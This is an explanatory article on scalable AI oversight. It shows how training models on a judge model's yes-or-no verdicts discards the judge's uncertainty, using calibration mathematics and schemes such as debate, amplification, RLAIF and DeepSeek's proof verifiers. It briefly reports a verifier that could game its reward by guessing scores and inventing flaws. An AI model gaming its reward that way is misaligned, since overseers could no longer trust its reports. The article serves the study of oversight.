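# How uncertainty is lost when AI systems are trained on a later judge's yes-or-no verdict

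## What is a yes-or-no verdict in AI oversight, and which schemes train on one?

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and using the results to train them. People did most of the checking at first, but other AI systems increasingly do it. One model produces an answer, a second model judges it, and training rewards the first model for answers the second accepts. The second model is often uncertain, but its verdict, the judgment it passes on, is usually much less detailed than its full assessment. In the simplest case, the verdict is only a yes or no.

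Suppose one model writes a proof and a second model, the judge, estimates a 60% chance that it is right. The judge can reply only "correct" or "incorrect", so it replies "correct". The training algorithm converts that reply into a reward of 1, which makes similar proofs more likely in future by the same amount as if the judge had been 99.9% sure. If the 60% estimate is well calibrated, about four in ten such rewards go to wrong proofs, but the reward contains no information about the judge's uncertainty.

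The judge may itself have learned from the judgments of a third system, and so on back to a human or a checkable fact. Such a sequence is a chain. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A proof-writing model is rewarded with the score that a verifier model gives its proof: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored on the same scale. Another model, the meta-verifier, graded the verifier's written reports, because the verifier could otherwise earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing flaws. In the last two rounds of training, labels generated automatically from many verifier and meta-verifier reports completely replaced scoring by mathematicians.

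### Why AI systems judge AI systems

The most obvious reason is volume. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the results had complete certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person or an AI system has to read the argument for the other 58%.

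Mathematics is also the easy case, because it can be checked mechanically. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list outcomes that people struggle to evaluate directly, such as machine code, a corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, however, a person can judge those lines quickly. More effort by an unaided person doesn't always help. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had participants research a language model's answers online, the participants became more confident in the answers, including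 the wrong ones.

These schemes rely on an assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions. Because such a question has only two possible answers, checking an answer without an explanation can be as hard as working it out. Judging is easier again when the judge also gets an explanation to check.

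### Credence, verdict and the measures of calibration

A *credence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a judge or model gives to a claim. In the opening example it is 0.6. A language model's credence can be measured as the probability it puts on the word "correct" as against "incorrect", the share of "correct" among its repeated answers, or a number it writes down when asked. These methods can give different values.

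A *verdict* is the coarse judgment that the judge passes on, and the *threshold* is the credence at which the verdict switches from no to yes. With a threshold of 0.5, credences of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.99 all become "yes", and 0.49 becomes "no". This merging of different credences is called coarsening. Instructions to the judge can move the threshold. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prompts an AI proof grader to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified, which amounts to a higher threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a proof with credence 0.6 gets the same "no" as nonsense, so a stricter judge still discards uncertainty.

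Some judges give grades instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A grade can express more uncertainty than a yes or no, but it does not necessarily measure it. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small proof-writing model on grades from 0 to 7, which an AI judge assigns using a rubric that another AI wrote. A 5 on that scale means that the proof falls two points short, and the judge may be certain of this or quite unsure. DeepSeek's 0.5 likewise describes a proof with small faults. The judge's prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) instead uses a scale of certainty from 1 to 10, where 10 means "certainly correct" and 5 means uncertain.

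*Ground truth* is whether the claim is true, so a proof with a fatal gap has a ground truth of 0 even if three judges in a row have returned 1. The *target* is the quantity a system is trained to predict or rewarded for matching. In the opening example, the judge's credence is 0.6, the target is 1, and the ground truth is either 0 or 1, but no one involved knows which.

A judge is *calibrated* if a share p of the claims to which it gives credence p are true. For example, a judge that gives a credence of 0.6 to each of 100 proofs is calibrated against ground truth if 60 of them are right. If all 100 proofs received the verdict "correct", a model that gave each a credence of 1.0 would be perfectly calibrated against the verdicts, but its credence would be 40 percentage points higher than the share of proofs that are right. Such a model has *false confidence*, meaning that its credence is closer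 to 0 or 1 than the share of true claims warrants.

Two measures recur in the experimental work. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups claims by similar credence and averages the gap between the stated credence and the share that proves true. If a judge gives a credence of 0.9 to each of 50 proofs, 40 of them right, and 0.6 to each of another 50, 30 of them right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between credence and outcome, and lower is better. A credence of 0.6 scores 0.16 when the proof is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, so the score over 100 such proofs, 60 of them right, is 0.24.

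A judge can be calibrated without distinguishing right proofs from wrong ones. If half the proofs are right, a judge that gives every proof 0.5 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated judge that sorts the same proofs into credences of 0.9 and 0.1 also has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.09, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

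The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. With a credence of 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.40 for stating 1. A penalty equal to the absolute gap between statement and outcome lacks this property, because the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1. DeepSeek trained its verifier on a reward of this second type, 1 minus the absolute gap between the verifier's score and the expert's. If the verifier assigns 60% probability to an expert score of 1 and 40% to a score of 0, it maximizes its expected reward by answering 1.

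### Who grades whom in the main schemes

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains a chain of agents to help a person judge. In step 1, a reward model learns to predict a person's feedback, and agent A₁ trains to earn high reward from it. In step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the person evaluate agent Aₖ. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, the person would rely on helpers that summarize the plot or check the grammar, each trained by the same method on its narrower task. The feedback could take various forms, for example a comparison or a score. Leike and colleagues expect the person's share of the work to shrink as the chain grows, and suggest that it may become "increasingly coarse-grained".

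In iterated amplification, a model helps produce its own training targets. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human who faces a question too hard to answer alone. The human breaks it into subquestions, copies of the model X answer them, and the human combines their answers into a final one. X is trained to predict that final answer, which makes it a better helper in the next round. To save human time, another model learns to imitate the human's part and generates the training data. No separate judge evaluates X's work, but when the question is yes-or-no, the final answer is a single bit, as is any yes-or-no subanswer used to produce it.

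The single-bit verdict is most visible in debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents each state an answer to a question and take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximize its probability of winning. Here too, a model that predicts the human's decision can judge most of the debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded payoff instead. One player solves a mathematics problem, the other criticizes the solution, and a weaker language model, which receives no training itself, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the votes are yes, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Whether this share reflects the judge's credence depends on how the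 judge votes. A judge that is 60% sure the answer is right and always picks the likelier option votes yes all eight times.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model in place of the people who judge responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe for training chatbots. In the standard recipe, people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well with the preference model. Each comparison supplies, in the words of Shah and colleagues, "at most a single bit of information", or slightly more if draws are possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers response y₁ to y₂ with the probability that an AI does. In the early version of *Constitutional AI* (2022), a feedback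 model read two responses together with a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and its probabilities for the two options became the preference model's targets. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues also tried a direct variant without a preference model, in which the reward comes straight from an off-the-shelf language model.

In open consultancy, a less well-known scheme, a model picks a side of a yes-or-no question and argues for it. An evaluator then states the probability that this side is right, and that probability is the model's reward. Recchia and colleagues trace the scheme to a 2024 definition by Roger.

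| Scheme | Who judges | What goes back to the learner | What anchors the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | A person with help from the previous agent; a reward model stands in for the person | Left open: one bit for a comparison, or a score | Human feedback at every level |
| Iterated amplification | No separate judge: a human, or a model of the human, composes the target from the learner's own subanswers | An answer; one bit if the question is yes-or-no | The human's way of splitting questions and combining answers |
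| Debate, as first proposed | A human, or a model that predicts the human | One bit: who won | Human judgment of the debate |
| Debate training by Kenton and colleagues | A weaker language model that stays fixed | A share of eight votes | The fixed judge; known answers serve only to measure the result |
| RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* | A language model with a written principle | A probability, by way of a preference model | The written principles, and human labels for helpfulness |
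| Proof training by Shao and colleagues | A trained verifier | One of three grades | Mathematicians' scores; automatic labels in the last two rounds |
| Proof training by Qu and colleagues | A language model with a rubric | A grade from 0 to 7 | The rubric, which another AI wrote |
| Open consultancy | An evaluator | A probability | The evaluator's own judgment |

### Whether the verdict is right, and whether the doubt gets through

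The verdict a model is trained on can be wrong, and AI judges of proofs still make mistakes often, mostly by being too lenient. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked models to decide whether advanced proofs were valid and to find the errors in them. The best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected flawed proofs for the right reasons 55.8% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b the figure was 32.0%, although it passed more than 95% of the valid proofs. Qu and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family as their judge, but gave it a rubric, which should help. When the judges' reasons were scored as well as their verdicts, the average rate of correct rejections fell by 12.3 points, so a fair number of the correct verdicts had rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

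Whether a judge is well calibrated and whether its doubt reaches the learner are separate questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge has a credence of 0.6 that an answer is correct. If it must give a yes-or-no verdict, "correct" is its best choice, and the learner receives a 1 instead of 0.6. Now suppose another judge reports its credence directly, giving 0.95 to each proof in a set where only 60% are right. The learner receives the judge's exact credence and inherits its overconfidence.

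Inaccurate verdicts and lost doubt need different remedies. More expert labels or a critic that points out flaws can make verdicts more accurate. But they reduce the loss of doubt only to the extent that they move the judge's credences close to 0 or 1, and a well-calibrated judge will often have to remain uncertain on the hard questions for which people build these chains. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. The same question applies to lost doubt, even in a chain where every verdict was the best the judge could have given.

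## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict a judge's verdict?

Several of these schemes include a model trained only to predict someone else's judgment, such as the preference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback or the model X in iterated amplification. If we consider just one judge and one model that learns from it, we can use elementary probability to work out what the model will learn.

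### The best prediction of a yes or a no

Let V be the verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model receives the claim and anything that comes with it, such as a proof, and outputs a number q between 0 and 1. Training penalizes the distance between q and V. The Brier penalty is (q − V)². Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the usual choice for language models. It is −log q when V is 1 and −log(1 − q) when V is 0.

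Let m be the probability of a yes given everything the model can see. The expected Brier penalty is then

m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = (q − m)² + m(1 − m).

The last term does not depend on q, so the model does best when q equals m. The same is true under log loss, where the expected penalty has slope (q − m) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = m. Given enough data and a large enough model, training pushes q toward m.

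m is the probability that the judge says yes, and the formula does not include whether the claim is true. Suppose the judge has a threshold of 0.5 and the model can tell from a proof what the judge's credence will be. Then m is 1 for every proof that gives the judge a credence of at least 0.5, and 0 for every other proof. If a proof gives the judge a credence of 0.6, the model learns to output 1. This output minimizes the training penalty, which is always 0 for an output of 1 and would always be 0.16 for an output of 0.6.

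When the model can't predict the judge's credence, it learns to give outputs between 0 and 1, but these reflect how often the judge says yes, which is a poor guide to how often the proofs are right. Suppose the judge can look up citations in a database and the model can't. In a batch of proofs that all look alike to the model, the judge reaches a credence of 0.9 on half and 0.4 on the other half. It passes only the first half, so the model learns to output 0.5. If the judge is calibrated against ground truth, 65% of the proofs are right, and the model is underconfident. If the 0.4 were 0.6 instead, the judge would pass every proof and the model would learn to output 1, although only 75% would be right.

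### The shape of the judge's response

Some judges have no sharp threshold between no and yes. A *response curve* g(c) gives the probability of a yes verdict when the judge's credence is c. When the model can infer c from the claim, it learns to output g(c) rather than c, so training on the verdict shifts its output by g(c) − c.

The curve is a step if the judge applies a fixed threshold without noise, and a smooth S-curve if the judge is noisy. Language models that reason at length before answering can reach different conclusions on different runs, and one simple way to describe this is to add random noise to the credence before comparing it with the threshold. If the judge instead says yes with a probability equal to its credence, the curve is the diagonal, g(c) = c. The table gives the value the model learns in each case, with a threshold of 0.5 and normally distributed noise.

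| Judge's credence | Step | S-curve, wobble with standard deviation 0.1 | S-curve, wobble with standard deviation 0.3 | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99997 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

With the larger noise, the model comes within about 0.04 of the judge's credence in all three rows. This is luck, since the size of a judge's noise need not depend on how uncertain the judge is. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the three values would be 0.38, 0.54 and 0.66, which are much too close to 0.5.

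Unlike a step, an S-curve can also be reversed in principle. Someone who knows the curve can work back from an output of 0.84 to a credence of 0.6. In practice, the ends of the curve are too flat for this. With the smaller wobble, a judge with a credence of 0.9 returns a no about once in 32,000 verdicts, and few training sets are large enough to tell that rate from zero.

A developer may try to make verdicts more reliable by polling a judge several times and keeping only the majority answer. This can steepen the curve that relates the judge's credence to the chance of a yes. If a judge with a credence of 0.6 says yes 60% of the time, a majority of nine votes is a yes 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes is a yes 98% of the time. The majority is more consistent than a single vote, but a model trained on it will be much more confident than the judge was.

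### When the judge's credence is the target

Now suppose the judge reports its credence instead of a verdict, and the model is trained to predict that credence. By the same derivation, the model learns the judge's average credence over claims the model can't tell apart. In the batch with credences of 0.9 and 0.4, it learns 0.65, which is the share of proofs that are right.

The general reason is the law of iterated expectations, which states that averaging within groups and then averaging the group averages, weighted by size, gives the overall average. If the judge's credence is the true probability given the judge's information, and the model has only part of that information, then the model's average of those credences is the true probability given the model's information. The model therefore learns the right amount of doubt for the information it has, which may be more doubt than the judge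 has.

This holds only if the judge is calibrated against ground truth and its credence already takes account of everything the model can see. Having seen the same proof is not enough. For example, a calibrated judge might give every proof 0.5. Its credence would then reflect nothing in the proofs, and a model trained on it would learn to ignore them too.

A model trained to predict a judge's verdict can learn to ignore errors that it detects but the judge misses. Suppose a judge gives a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 proofs, and 90 of them are right, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. The ten wrong proofs share a subtle error that the model can detect and the judge cannot. The training target is 0.9 for all 100. If the model outputs 0 for a wrong proof, it receives a squared-error penalty of 0.81, so it learns to output 0.9 there as well. Its outputs remain calibrated, because 90% of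 the proofs are right, but their Brier score is 0.09, when the model could have scored 0 by using the error to separate the right proofs from the wrong ones.

The model can also end up miscalibrated when it and the judge each have information the other lacks. Suppose 60 of another 100 proofs are right, and the judge can check whether each theorem appears in a trusted reference. Of the 50 proofs whose theorems appear there, 45 are right, and of the other 50, 15 are right. The judge gives the two groups credences of 0.9 and 0.3, so it is calibrated. The model has no access to the reference, but it can detect algebraic slips, which occur in all 40 wrong proofs and in none of the right ones. The judge gives 5 of the wrong proofs a credence of 0.9 and the other 35 a credence of 0.3, so the model learns to give all 40 the average, 0.375, even though none of them is right. For the 60 right proofs,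 it learns 0.75.

This second condition is hard to meet in AI oversight. Shah and colleagues describe a principle of informed oversight that requires overseers to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and to judge that output correctly. These requirements are similar to the two conditions here. Shah and colleagues also expect AI judges to be weaker and cheaper than the systems they oversee, for reasons of scale, so the model will often have seen more than its judge. Debate and the other schemes with helpers are meant to narrow that gap by drawing out what the model knows, whereas passing on credences instead of verdicts doesn't narrow it.

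### A thousand claims

To see how much information a threshold discards, suppose the best case, in which the judge is calibrated against ground truth and knows at least as much as the model, and the model can predict its verdicts perfectly. The judge considers 1,000 claims and passes those to which it assigns a credence of 0.5 or more.

| Claims | Judge's credence | True claims | Verdict | Share true among all claims with that verdict |
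|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.9 | 360 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 240 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | No | 0.20 |

A model trained on the credences learns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Its Brier score against ground truth is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.164. A model trained on the verdicts learns 1 for the first 800 claims and 0 for the rest. It is wrong on the 200 false claims that the judge passed and the 40 true ones that it rejected, so its Brier score is 0.240. Ignoring the judge and giving every claim a credence of 0.64, the overall share of true claims, would score 0.230, which is better. Under log loss the verdict-trained model does even worse, because a credence of exactly 1 in a false claim gets an infinite penalty.

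Suppose that people check a sample of the claims, find that 75% of the yes verdicts and 20% of the no verdicts are true, and replace the model's 1 and 0 with 0.75 and 0.2. The score improves to 0.8 × 0.1875 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.182. The correction reduces the error by 0.058, but the error is still 0.018 higher than it would have been with the credences.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the general formula behind this subtraction. Let q be the model's output, r the share of true claims among those with that output, and c the judge's credence. If c is the true probability given what the judge knows, then

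average of (q − Y)² = average of (q − r)² + average of (r − c)² + average of c(1 − c),

where Y is the ground truth, 1 or 0. In the example this reads 0.240 = 0.058 + 0.018 + 0.164.

The 0.058 comes from treating a yes as certain when it means a 75% probability. A modest number of true labels can correct this false confidence. Checking 100 randomly chosen yes verdicts estimates the 75% with a standard error of about four percentage points. More verdicts from the same judge don't help, because the model already predicts them without error.

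The 0.018 measures information that the threshold destroyed. Among the 800 claims with a yes, half have a credence of 0.9 and half 0.6, and the verdict does not distinguish them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration, meaning any rule that replaces each output with a corrected one, can reduce only the first term. The second shrinks only if the score retains more information. A model could still learn to separate the two kinds of claim if it had enough true labels for individual claims and could detect what sets them apart, but the verdicts would not help it do so.

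The permanent loss equals the variance of the judge's credences within each verdict, averaged over all claims, so it is larger when the merged claims have more widely spread credences. The no verdicts contribute nothing, because all 200 rejected claims have the same credence. If the 800 passed claims had been split evenly between 0.99 and 0.51, their overall rate would still be 75%, but the loss would rise from 0.018 to 0.046.

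The remaining 0.164 is the uncertainty that the judge could not resolve. Someone with only the judge's information could not reduce it, but a better-informed judge would have a smaller figure.

Statisticians have drawn this distinction for decades, first with weather forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg used "refinement" for what separates an informative forecaster from an uninformative one when both are calibrated, according to *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013). The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits them with showing in 1983 that any proper scoring rule can be split into a calibration part and a refinement part. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the loss from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities "grouping loss". A threshold creates this loss, and the expected calibration error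 does not detect it. In the thousand claims, that error falls from 0.24 to 0 after the relabeling, so someone who saw only this number could conclude that the problem had gone away.

### Why one bit can be enough

A model can learn uncertainty from yes-or-no labels if the mix of labels reflects it. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each toss produces one bit, but about 40% of the tosses are tails, so a model trained on them with a proper scoring rule learns a probability of 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, its estimate will usually be within about three percentage points. A judge with a steady credence of 0.6 and a fixed threshold below that will say yes every time, so a model trained on those verdicts learns a probability near 1.

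In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this on AI judges. They trained two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state the probability that people would prefer one response to another. The labels came from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given a randomly chosen persona for each judgment so that repeated judgments of the same pair could differ. The researchers compared two training methods, each using 50,000 labels. The first collected ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to reproduce their average. The second collected one yes-or-no label for each of 50,000 pairs and rewarded the judge by the Brier score of its stated probability.

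The mean squared error against the personas' actual split was lower with single labels than with averages, at 0.076 versus 0.097 for Gemma and 0.089 versus 0.114 for Qwen. Li and colleagues also prove that a judge that maximizes the Brier reward states the true preference probability for almost every pair, even though it sees only ones and zeros. The comparison does not isolate the label format, because the two groups also differed in training method and in the number of distinct pairs, and Li and colleagues credit the variety of prompts for the lower error. Still, the result shows that one-bit labels need not produce an overconfident judge.

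Processing damages the labels when it removes the mix of verdicts. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this with majority votes in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Their toy dataset has two clear-cut clusters of points and a middle cluster where 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. The majority vote therefore gives every point in the middle cluster the same label. Tao and colleagues trained a small network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw scores by a constant to make all its outputs more or less extreme. Fitted to the majority labels, the correction reduced the expected calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. It also increased the error against the annotators' real split from 6.26% to 9.64%, which a check against the majority labels alone would have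 missed.

The same happened with real annotators. CIFAR-10H is a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each. An image classifier corrected with majority labels had an error of 4.29% against the annotators' split. When Tao and colleagues instead drew one annotator's label at random for each image, the error was 1.53%, practically the same as with the full set of labels (1.51%), even though each image still supplied just one label. More flexible corrections fitted to the majority labels did not help, because those labels were the wrong target. The most flexible one left an error of 4.46%.

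These were corrections applied after training. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) instead compares models trained on a single collapsed label per item with models trained on the full spread of annotators' labels, using three datasets of text and images. The single-label models gave sharply peaked predictions even where annotators disagreed, and they began to overfit earlier. Keeping the spread did not reduce accuracy on any dataset, and it significantly improved accuracy on one that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

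*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the point to graded ratings. Many datasets record human judgments on a Likert scale, such as 1 to 5 for how strongly a rater agrees. Developers usually average the ratings, sort them into a few classes or reduce them to yes or no. Averaging keeps a graded number but loses the disagreement. For example, five raters who all choose 3 have the same mean as a panel that chooses 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. The researchers instead trained models on the observed distribution of ratings. Across several subjective tasks, these models' predictions were better calibrated and closer to the distribution of human judgments than those of models trained on collapsed ratings. Their predictive performance was similar or better, and they needed much less correction afterward.

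In all four of these studies, the target was a spread of opinion. When a panel splits 60 to 40 over whether a joke is offensive, every member may be sure of their answer, whereas a single judge with a credence of 0.6 in a proof is unsure about a matter of fact. The mathematics is the same in both cases, because either gives a model a 0.6 to learn or lose. Matching the panel is enough for the joke, but matching the judge doesn't show whether 60% of such proofs are right.

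### Which decisions a verdict can still serve

A defender of verdicts could reply that somebody has to decide whether to use the proof, and that this decision is also a yes or a no. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a reply succeeds. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he asked when one experiment, meaning any source of signals about an unknown fact, is better than another. The standard answer is that A is at least as informative as B if a person with access to A can do at least as well in every possible decision as one with access to B. This holds exactly when someone could produce B's signals from A's, by merging them or adding noise, without looking at the fact itself.

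By this test, the verdict is the inferior experiment, because anyone who knows the credence and the threshold can work out the verdict. The credence is therefore at least as good for every decision. The two are equally good when the decision has the same threshold as the judge, but the verdict can be worse when the threshold is different.

Suppose someone uses a claim only if its probability reaches a cutoff, and that using a claim exactly at the cutoff breaks even on average. With a cutoff of 0.7, for example, using a true claim gains 3 points and using a false one loses 7. The table gives the total points for all 1,000 claims.

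| Cutoff | Gain if true, loss if false | With the credences | With verdicts relabeled 0.75 and 0.20 | With verdicts read as 1 and 0 | With no judge, 0.64 for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9, 1 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 5,200 | 5,400 |
| 0.5 | 5, 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.7 | 3, 7 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2, 8 | 400 | 0 | −400 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5, 9.5 | 0 | 0 | −1,600 | 0 |

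With a cutoff of 0.5, the defender is right and nothing is lost, even if the user treats a yes as certain. With a cutoff of 0.7, the user gains half as much from the relabeled verdicts as from the credences, because they can't separate the claims at 0.9 from those at 0.6 and have to accept all 800. With a cutoff of 0.8, the user has to reject all 800, including the 400 at 0.9 that were worth using. False confidence also does the most damage at the two highest cutoffs, since a user who reads a yes as 1 keeps accepting claims that are too likely to be wrong. High cutoffs make sense wherever an error would have serious consequences, as when a hundred later results will depend on a proof.

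Raising the judge's threshold helps one user but hurts another. With a threshold of 0.8, the judge passes just the 400 claims at 0.9. Its verdicts are then worth 800 points to the user with a cutoff of 0.7, as much as the credences, but the user with a cutoff of 0.5 gets 1,600 instead of 2,000. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that, for questions with two possible answers, a comparison of two judges depends on how often each passes false claims and how often each rejects true ones. The stricter judge passes fewer false claims but rejects more true ones, so neither judge is better for every user.

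Blackwell's ordering leaves many such pairs unranked, and in its classical form it compares only calibrated predictors. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) extend the comparison to miscalibrated predictors by measuring the largest advantage one predictor can have over another across all decisions of a standard size. Calibration alone is a poor guide to which predictor is more useful. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster correctly announces 0% or 100% on 99% of days and says 49% or 51% on the rest, with rain more likely on the 49% days than on the 51% days. This forecaster is miscalibrated, yet Feng and colleagues find its forecasts at least as good as the constant 50% for every decision, and often better.

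Verdicts read as 1 and 0 are informative, but they are better than having no judge only at cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7, and worse at 0.8 and 0.95. Whether a falsely confident model is better than an ignorant but calibrated one depends on what people use it for, and nobody may know that yet during training. The practical argument against applying a threshold early in a chain is that it commits every later user to the judge's cutoff.

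### Calibrated to the best available signal

Developers can rarely calibrate a judge against ground truth, because the schemes are meant for questions whose answers nobody can easily check. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore ask only that a judge's uncertainty be well calibrated "with respect to the most reliable oversight signal available". They add that training a judge on the target distribution with a proper scoring rule produces this calibration automatically, which is the result derived at the start of this section, q = m. The calibration is not automatic for judges built from general-purpose language models, whose reports of their own uncertainty Shah and colleagues describe as spotty.

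This standard suits its intended purpose, which is to let a judge that is cheap to run recognize when to ask a stronger overseer for guidance. To decide this, the judge needs to predict what the overseer would say. If it is 99% sure that the overseer would agree with it, asking is mostly wasted effort.

But a judge calibrated to the best available signal is calibrated to the truth only if, at every credence the judge states, the signal's yes rate matches the share of true claims. The two rates can differ because the signal is mistaken. If a panel of experts accepts 70% of a set of similar-looking proofs and only 60% are right, a judge that states 0.7 for each is calibrated to the panel but overconfident by ten percentage points. The rates can also differ when the panel makes no avoidable mistake, as when it has a well-founded credence of 0.6 in each proof of a batch and reports "correct"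 every time. A judge calibrated to those reports can predict them with certainty, so nothing prompts it to request guidance, even though four in ten of the proofs are wrong.

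## What happens to doubt when verdicts pass through many judges in a row?

A single link between a judge and a model replaces the judge's credence c with g(c), the value of the response curve at c. The effect of many links depends on what information each judge has. A judge may have no new evidence, or it may have its own evidence and either the last verdict or all the earlier ones.

### No new evidence along the way

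Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in a claim, and no later stage gets any more information about it. A model trained on the person's verdicts learns a credence of g(0.6). If that model then judges another in the same way, the second model learns g(g(0.6)), and each further judge applies g once more.

If every judge uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first judge turns a confidence of 0.6 into 1 and later judges leave it at 1, so fifty judges in a row produce the same false confidence as one.

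Majority voting works more slowly. Suppose each judge draws three sampled verdicts, each a yes with probability equal to its credence, and passes on the majority. The majority is a yes if all three draws are yes or exactly two are, so

g(c) = c³ + 3c²(1 − c) = 3c² − 2c³.

A credence of 0.6 becomes 0.648 after one link, then 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972. After five links, a slight lean toward yes has become near certainty, although no one has looked at the claim again.

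The same formula usually appears as an argument for voting. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, derive it for three judges who are each right with probability p and whose errors are independent. If p is between 0.5 and 1, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and with enough judges it is almost always right, which is Condorcet's jury theorem. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. But three draws from one judge's credence all reflect a single assessment of the claim. If that judge is calibrated at 0.6, the majority of the draws matches the truth only 53% of the time (0.648 × 0.6 + 0.352 × 0.4), whereas always saying yes would be right 60% of the time.

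The long-run effect of a response curve depends on its fixed points, which are the credences it leaves unchanged, and on its slope at those points. The majority-of-three curve has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Its slope at 0.5 is 1.5, so each link multiplies a nearby credence's distance from 0.5 by about 1.5. Its slope at 0 and 1 is zero, and credences that come near either end settle there. Even a credence of 0.51 reaches 0.92 after ten links. If a curve's slope at 0.5 is less than 1, credences move toward 0.5 instead. The table follows a credence of 0.6 through the curves of the previous section and the majority of three.

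| Response curve | Slope at 0.5 | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 5 links | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 0.5 | Vertical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |
| S-curve, noise 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| S-curve, noise 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The S-curve with noise of 0.3 looked almost harmless over one link, but over many links it moves every credence above 0.5 to about 0.92 and every credence below 0.5 to about 0.08. A claim that started at 0.6 ends up with far too much confidence and one that started at 0.99 with too little, and the two become indistinguishable.

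With noise of 1.0, a claim that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.504 after five links, and one that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.501. If about half of all the claims are true, the outputs are roughly calibrated but useless, because they barely distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones.

Response curves can also be lopsided. If each judge returns yes only when all three draws are yes, then g(c) = c³, and a credence of 0.9 falls to 0.73 after one link, 0.39 after two and 0.06 after three. Each judge's rule is cautious, but applying it repeatedly leaves the last model nearly certain that a probably correct claim is wrong.

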